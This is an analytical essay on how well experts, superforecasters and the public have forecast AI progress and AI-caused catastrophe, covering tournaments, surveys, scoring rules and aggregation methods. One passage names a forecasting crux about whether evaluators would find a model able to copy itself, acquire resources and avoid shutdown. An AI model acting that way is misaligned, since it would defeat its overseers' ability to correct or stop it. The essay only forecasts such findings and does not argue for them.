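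Months of argument had little effect. The experts lowered their estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger gives even that convergence little weight, because the participants influenced each other and the news may also have changed their forecasts.

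Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The institute surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%. After the researchers showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, their median fell to one in 30 million. This 600,000-fold change is far larger than any choice of aggregation method could produce. The lower figure isn't necessarily better, because many of these people seem to have picked the lowest probability on the list. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, and he thought it was an open question how they would react.

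### How the short-run forecasts did

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

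The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median was more accurate than about 84% of participants. This is good evidence for combining forecasts, but not for using the median in particular.

Individual participants failed to beat either a forecast of no change or an extrapolation of the current trend. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change forecast, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. Skilled forecasters have little chance to outperform others on such questions, which may also help explain why the two groups look equal.

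### Four AI questions

The groups differed most on AI. Language models did much better than participants expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to these outcomes.

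| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these figures are presumably the probabilities each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. A group that expects more progress gets a higher figure whatever the result, so 24.6% against 9.7% doesn't by itself prove that the experts were more accurate. But every figure in the table is below 50%, so the results were higher than both groups expected, and the experts had given results that high more probability.

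These four outcomes seem to justify only modestly more weight for AI experts on AI questions. The experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters', and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. If the questions were independent, someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress should now favour the experts by 65 to 1. If all four outcomes reflect a single surprise, that person should favour the experts by only about one typical ratio, or 2.8 to 1. The second figure seems closer to the truth, because the benchmarks all test language models and the Olympiad result depended on the same rapid improvement in mathematical reasoning as the MATH score.

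The experts may have done better than the superforecasters on the AI questions because they were generally optimistic about technology, not because they knew more about AI. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

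The evidence supports giving experts somewhat more weight on near-term AI capabilities, but not on catastrophes. Weighting could not have corrected the forecasts fully, because both groups underestimated the results and no weighted average could have been higher than the experts' own forecasts. Extremizing would have made the forecasts less accurate, since all eight were below 50% and it would have pushed them lower.

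### Short-run accuracy and risk by 2100

The institute also compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the least accurate quarter.

One interpretation is that short-run accuracy carries no information about long-run judgment. This is plausible because the two tasks require different knowledge. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores from recent trends, but the risk by 2100 depends on many things for which no trend exists, such as how governments will respond to AI and whether developers can control very capable systems. Before the scoring, Karger expected the short-run results to reveal little about long-run risk, for much the same reason.

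The other reading is that 38 questions are too few to detect a relationship that exists. In the IARPA tournament, where a season had about 120 questions, people's ranks in one season had a correlation of 0.38 with their ranks in the next. The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates how reliable a test would be if it were shorter, implies that scores on 38 questions would have a correlation of only about 0.16 with scores on another 38 of the same kind. With that much luck in the scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and estimates of risk would show up as about 0.16. Among 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would have missed a true correlation of 0.4 nearly half the time. The chance of missing it was probably higher still, because the tournament only required people to answer a random subset of the short-run questions.

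The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence that there is no relationship. It makes a very strong relationship unlikely, since a true correlation of 0.8 would have appeared as about 0.3, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

More questions of the same kind might not help, though. The institute found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the people most concerned about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones. Two people who give the same short-run forecasts will get the same scores however many questions they answer, so researchers need questions on which they disagree to find out which of them to trust.

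Even a perfectly measured correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates would not show whether their skill transfers to questions about risk. Suppose the right figure for some risk is 2%. The accurate forecasters all answer between 1% and 4%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 0.1% and the other half say 30%. Accuracy could then be uncorrelated with the estimates, because the errors go both ways, even though giving the accurate forecasters more weight would clearly help. Testing for transfer requires outcomes for both the questions used to measure accuracy and the questions about risk.

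Weighting the participants by their short-run accuracy would probably barely change the group's combined estimate for 2100, so for now neither side can claim that the best forecasters agree with it.

The next questions come due in 2030 and include global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, spending on computing research and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave the Bostrom question a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the organisers' plan to measure how accuracy on the 2024 questions correlates with accuracy on those due in 2030 and 2050. The 2030 comparison would give direct evidence on whether skill over two years carries over to eight years, but not on whether it carries over to forecasting catastrophes.

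### Paying people to predict each other

The tournament rewarded long-run forecasts using reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what another group of good forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to look hard for the truth do best by doing the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people will converge on without conferring.

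However, people can converge on other answers too. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer, and the prize is the same whether they agree on zero or on 500 million. The proposed remedy is to make sure that at least one of them, Anna, always does the work and that the others know it, so they must do it too to match her. This assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer, but people in the tournament worked for months and still disagreed by a factor of eight.

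The paper also has a formal model, in which a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize. Let α be the importance she gives to being right and π the importance of matching the others. Her best forecast is then a weighted average:

Forecast = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

If she thinks the others are unbiased, the two estimates are the same and she reports what she believes. But if she believes the risk is 2%, expects the others to say 10%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report (2% + 4 × 10%) / 5 = 8.4%. The main objection to the method is that it rewards agreement even when the forecaster thinks the group is wrong.

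Karger and colleagues recognise the problem, but argue that people have no reason to expect bias from forecasters with strong records, and that large teams make private information less of a concern. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5%. These arguments are reasonable for forecasts of next month's oil price but weaker for AI catastrophe, because the forecasters' strong records come from other subjects and a participant may well believe that one group has misjudged the whole issue.

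The experiment supporting reciprocal scoring took place in June 2021. The researchers asked 1,284 members of the public ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first could win $100 for accuracy, the second could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The researchers measured errors relative to the lottery group's, where lower is better. The median was −0.53 for people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery.

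Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as paying for accuracy when forecasters gave single best guesses. It did slightly worse on full probability distributions (−0.51 compared with −0.61), a statistically significant difference. This second result is important because uncertainty matters more than best guesses when the subject is a rare disaster.

The experiment also used questions on which expert consensus was likely to be close to the truth. The superforecasters were the most accurate group, at −0.87, so anybody who predicted their forecasts well would also be fairly accurate. Nobody knows whether a panel on extinction is a similarly good target. The experiment shows that people make an effort when their pay depends on other people's forecasts, but not that the method can correct a panel that is wrong.

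The tournament participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. If people who predict others' views well also predict events well, this is evidence for the lower estimates. But people often assume that others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' forecasts, as they would if they made this assumption in a group where most estimates were low. They would then score badly at predicting others' views even if they were right about AI.

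### The search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive approach. It paid 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The concerned group were experts recommended by the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

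Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion. The concerned group's median estimate went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

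Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being, within the next thousand years. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450.

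Participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

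The effect is so small because the sceptics thought such a finding was very unlikely. They gave it a probability of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For those figures to be consistent, their estimate would have to fall only slightly without the finding, to about 0.09%, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is about 0.1%.

Participants said that progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects would not change their minds much, but these are some of the easiest subjects to collect resolved questions on. A track record could therefore include hundreds of benchmark forecasts and still contain very little that either side would accept as evidence about catastrophe. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' best ones were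 about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

Another strong crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Updating on the views of trusted colleagues may be sensible, but if everyone does it, the group can shift a long way on very little new evidence.

### Combining 20% and 0.12%

Suppose a policymaker asks for one number. The mean of the two group estimates is

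(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.1%

For the geometric mean of odds, 20% becomes odds of 0.25 and 0.12% becomes odds of 0.0012. The square root of their product is 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. The two methods differ by a factor of six, and extremizing the second result by 1.5 would lower it to 0.2%.

The weights matter as much as the method. The next table shows what happens when one group counts for more than the other.

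| Weight on the concerned group | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

With equal weights, the mean is about half of the concerned group's estimate. It would barely change if the sceptics had said 0.012%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.5%. As the concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project, the mean fell from 12.6% to 10.1%, but the geometric mean of odds fell only from 1.8% to 1.7%.

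The mean is the correct answer for someone who thinks that one of the two groups is exactly right but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the groups started from the same place and then saw different evidence, which doesn't describe these participants very well. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Much of the gap between 20% and 0.12% probably comes from these starting points, but the geometric mean of odds treats it all as a difference in evidence.

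No existing track record is enough to choose between the mean and the geometric mean of odds, because forecasters rarely disagree as much on resolved questions as they do on catastrophe. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.5%. These results are so close that even hundreds of similar questions would barely distinguish the methods. The two groups' estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 167. A few dozen independent questions with a split that wide could begin to show whether such events happen closer to 10% of the time, as the mean implies, or 1.7%, as the geometric mean of odds implies. Nobody has assembled such a set, and the method that did better on it might not do better on catastrophes.

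Karger also warns against assuming that the right answer lies between the two estimates, and suggests that people who need a number try both groups' estimates and see whether their decision changes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger of engineered pandemics, uses the tournament's forecasts as its standard for future biological risk. Its results depend heavily on whether the forecasts come from the superforecasters or the experts. In such cases, a single pooled figure would hide the disagreement that matters most to the decision.

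## Surveys and panels on AI progress, 2024 to 2026

In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated language models. Forecasters have since been able to learn from ChatGPT and several later generations of models. Their newer forecasts come mainly from an open online survey about the year 2025 and a standing panel that answers new questions every month or so. Enough of these questions have now been resolved to show whether forecasters still underestimate the models.

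### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The group expected fast progress, with half predicting that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

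The combined forecast was the median of the individual forecasters' medians. The last column of the table shows how often their 80% intervals contained the right answer.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
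| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

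The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The worst miss on a benchmark was Cybench, where the crowd's forecast was 20 points too low. After reading the few dozen explanations that people gave, Epoch AI suspects this happened because some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

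A forecast of no change would have been less accurate than the median forecast on every question except public concern, where it would have been much more accurate. The gap was fairly small on SWE-bench. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the top score to 71.7%. A forecast that repeated that score would have missed by 9.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the median.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

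The near-perfect FrontierMath median is less impressive than it looks because pooling forecasts from before and after o3 cancelled out much of the error. The best score was 2% before o3 and about 24% after it. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30% below the final result, and the median of the later ones was about 10% too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it. With a different mix, the same beliefs would have produced a different median.

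Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored.

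### Intervals and timelines

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 valid 80% intervals contained the true value, close to the 80% expected if the intervals were well calibrated. But this result is based on only seven outcomes, and coverage was much worse on revenue than on most of the benchmarks. Only 35% to 40% of the people who answered a question gave a valid interval for it, and they may have been the more careful ones. (The OSWorld figure probably refers to an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected to 72.6%.)

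People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but they weren't more accurate. Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. Across the five benchmarks, the mean score was −0.014 for people who expected such machines by 2030 and +0.059 for those who expected them later. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

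Respondents who gave later dates for human-level machine intelligence predicted the benchmark scores just as well as those who gave earlier dates. This weakens the inference that AI is on track for 2030, the crowd's median date. The AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, points out that the crowd's benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" suggest that conclusion. Some respondents with later dates may think that benchmarks are a poor guide to when machines will be able to do everyone's job, and a year of benchmark scores can't test that belief.

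### Questions whose terms changed

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of rated risks in April 2025, so a forecasting question on whether that rating would rise from medium to high was annulled. The median forecaster had given a rise a 40% chance. If the answer had been "no", the crowd's average Brier score on the four risk questions would have been 0.233, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If it had been "yes", the average would have been 0.283, which is worse.

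OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025 without changing its name, and about 10% of the tasks use live data from the web. The starting score of 24.5% and the final score of 72.6% therefore come from substantially different tests, and some of the apparent gain may be due to the changes.

OpenAI itself measured the FrontierMath score of about 24% that people saw after o3, but Epoch AI measured the final score of 40.7%. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was only 18.7%. Someone who expected a gain of 16 points would have forecast 40% from OpenAI's figure and about 35% from Epoch AI's, so the mismatch may have made the crowd's median look more accurate than it was.

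The final RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had run the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on the benchmark, and they might have scored higher. Some forecasters also predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the seven tasks' estimated maximums, probably without looking at those maximums.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project resolved the questions and chose the scoring method, and he was also one of the forecasters. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, but an independent resolver would have been better, especially for questions as unclear as these.

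### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to follow how people's views change and build up a record for each of them, which a one-off survey can't do. The institute plans to run the panel until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

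*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that small changes in wording can produce very different answers in one-off expert surveys. Repeating a question with the same wording and the same people is therefore useful, because a change in the average answer is then much more likely to reflect a change of mind.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's first such comparison, which covered nine months. In it, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups narrowed by about half, though about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

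*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation in experts' forecasts roughly equally to disagreement between experts and to each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the spread of the experts' best guesses therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty. Professional background explains little of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert on questions about the pace of progress, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to do so by chance. Giving economists more weight than computer scientists, or the reverse, would probably change the combined forecast very little.

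### The panel's forecasts against outcomes

Few of the panel's questions have closed, because most run to the end of 2026 or later. But for some questions about the best score by a certain date, a model has already passed the median forecast, so the forecast was too low even though the final answer isn't known yet.

Experts most clearly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score expected for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

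The test is small, though. A reader of that post pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven points. The four leading models before it had solved one problem each, but three between them, so the jump in what AI could do was smaller than the jump in the top score. The problems also change over time, and the institute will accept the best score on any set, which favours higher forecasts. Even so, the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems out of 15. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a top score of 53% by the end of 2025, equivalent to eight problems.

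The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert three hours. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

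That result passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months to go. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, had forecast six hours for the end of the year and thought in October that this was on track. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the public's was 2037.

Such a question can become impossible to settle if nobody can measure the answer. In a related forecast from January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the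 true figure would exceed 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it.

But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range extends beyond both Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles, so the measurement could hardly distinguish a good forecast from a bad one. The test had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. A forecasting question based on a nearly saturated test can have a clear resolution rule and still resolve mostly on noise.

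AI progressed fastest in mathematics. Todd's own panel forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most. AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025, as the AI Digest crowd had forecast several months earlier, and 94% by September 2026. On this benchmark, a self-selected group of mostly junior enthusiasts therefore did better than a carefully recruited panel. One benchmark is too few to generalise from, but credentials did not guarantee a better forecast here.

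Experts on the panel also estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The median expert said 60%, the most optimistic quarter said at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30% or less. Todd put the probability of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

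The Brier scores for a "yes" are 0.16 for the median expert, 0.036 or better for the optimists and at least 0.49 for the pessimists. These scores don't reflect that the solution came 14 years before the deadline. Todd's forecast had an earlier deadline and scores 0.86, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel about AI's progress on hard mathematics tests. Comparing people on this question therefore requires probabilities for the same date. The wording also matters, because "substantially assist" is easier to achieve than "solve" but harder to judge. Official validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, so organisers who wait for it would record a 2026 event much later.

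### Forecasting the panel's own vote

One of the panel's early questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, completes years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Nobody can directly measure which scenario has come true, so the institute planned to have the panel vote at the end of 2030, and it asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario.

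The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities experts gave each scenario. Readers objected that a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, might give her a 90% chance of winning.

Two panelists could both answer 23% while holding different beliefs. One might be sure that the world in 2030 will fall somewhere between the scenarios and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel votes for rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Only the second gives any chance, 23%, to a clear majority for rapid progress, but their answers don't show this difference. In November 2025, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23%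 of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

For a later question on artificial general intelligence, the institute asked experts directly for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median answer was 80%, which is a forecast of the panel's vote rather than of the technology itself. The definition required a commercially available system that could outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

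The experts' median year of 2050 is conditional on the vote going that way before 2100. Combining the two answers as if they came from one person gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The December 2024 survey had 1,580, and AI Impacts published its results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

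In that survey, according to Todd, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution less than two years after the survey. The median was 28 years too late, which is a large error, but it doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to the first few years, so they may not have considered a solution in 2026 impossible.

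Forecasts from earlier rounds were more accurate. The 2016 survey asked about 32 specific milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed them after ChatGPT appeared. It judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall, although AI had already written school essays and still couldn't fold laundry.

Researchers' views can also change a lot between surveys. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Some of that change could reflect differences in who answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the 2023 response rate as 15%, much higher than the 4% for another large survey of researchers, and describes checks for bias among those who didn't reply. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem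 when it compares answers from the same 264 people over time.

The survey's headline dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The published date can therefore change because analysts use different methods, even if no researcher has changed an answer.

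### Todd's comparison of groups

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggested that when the leaders said something would happen in six months, it would have been sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

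In one of his examples, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Todd chose the questions and was one of the forecasters he graded. By his count, the outcome fell within his interval for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two were much too slow. Someone else could have picked questions that led to a different conclusion, and Todd says that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. Company leaders didn't answer the panel's questions, so anyone who grades them has to interpret public statements, which rarely have clear resolution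 rules.

The timing also favours his conclusion. If a model has scored 50% by October, a forecast of 30% for the end of December is already clearly too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until the year is over. Underestimates therefore show up in an October tally before overestimates do, just as events that came sooner than expected show up first in early tallies of questions about dates. The errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large to dismiss for this reason, but they don't show how common underestimates were across the whole panel.

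The AI Digest survey does not have this problem because all its questions closed at the same time. Five of its seven numerical forecasts were too low and the other two were too high. Two of the five underestimates, on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were very small.

### Does correcting for past errors help?

Forecasters have erred in different directions depending on the period, the type of question and who was forecasting. If they underestimated progress last time, raising their next forecasts may therefore not make them more accurate.

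| Forecasts | Type of question | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2016 | 32 milestones | About right overall |
| Metaculus, resolved by mid-2021 | Yes/no developments | Too fast, on weak evidence |
| Metaculus prize tournament, resolved by mid-2023 | Benchmarks | Too slow |
| Same tournament | Computing power and paper counts | Too fast |
| 2022 tournament | Language-model benchmarks | Too slow |
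| AI Digest, 2025 | Benchmarks | Mixed, more often too slow |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Revenue | Too slow |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Public concern | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Mostly measures of AI progress | Too fast |
| Expert panel, 2025–26 | Programming and mathematics | Too slow |

Correcting for the 2021 result would have made a later forecast less accurate. The Metaculus forecasts implied 17.5 developments, and 11 occurred, so the natural correction is to multiply probabilities by 11/17.5, or 0.63. In the 2022 tournament, this would have lowered the experts' probability of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad from 8.6% to 5.4%, and AI did reach that standard.

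Correcting each type of question separately is more likely to work, because benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low since Open Philanthropy's prize tournament. Adding a constant to the log-odds of each forecast score is a convenient way to raise it while keeping it between 0% and 100%.

One starting value for that constant comes from the prize tournament, where the median forecast for object detection was 58.9 and the result was 63.3, a difference of 0.19 in log-odds. Adding 0.19 to the log-odds of the later AI Digest medians for FrontierMath, OSWorld, SWE-bench and Cybench reduces their average error slightly, from 10.1 points to 9.2, but a single old benchmark is a weak basis for any correction.

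A larger constant of 0.5 would have reduced the error to 8.4 points, and a constant of 1 would have increased it to 11.5. But choosing 0.5 now would mean fitting the correction to outcomes that are already known. A fairer test within the survey is to estimate the constant from three benchmarks and apply it to the fourth, repeating this for each benchmark. The average error then rises to 12.0 points, because the correction worsens both the FrontierMath forecast, which was good, and the SWE-bench forecast, which was already too high.

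Applying the 2025 correction to 2026 forecasts moves them in the right direction, but by far too little. The correction is 0.27 in log-odds, the average error on the four AI Digest benchmarks. It raises the expert panel's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast from 14% to about 18%, but the result was at least 33%. It raises Todd's FrontierMath forecast from 32% to 38%, but the result was 94%. Perhaps the correction is too small because it comes from a crowd that already expected faster progress.

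A correction factor learned from one group's revenue forecasts can badly distort the forecast of someone who has already allowed for the error. The AI Digest forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Multiplying the superforecasters' $90 billion by that factor gives $171 billion, which may or may not be an improvement. The same correction would raise Todd's forecast for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 from $225 billion to $428 billion, though he thinks he may have been too optimistic at $225 billion.

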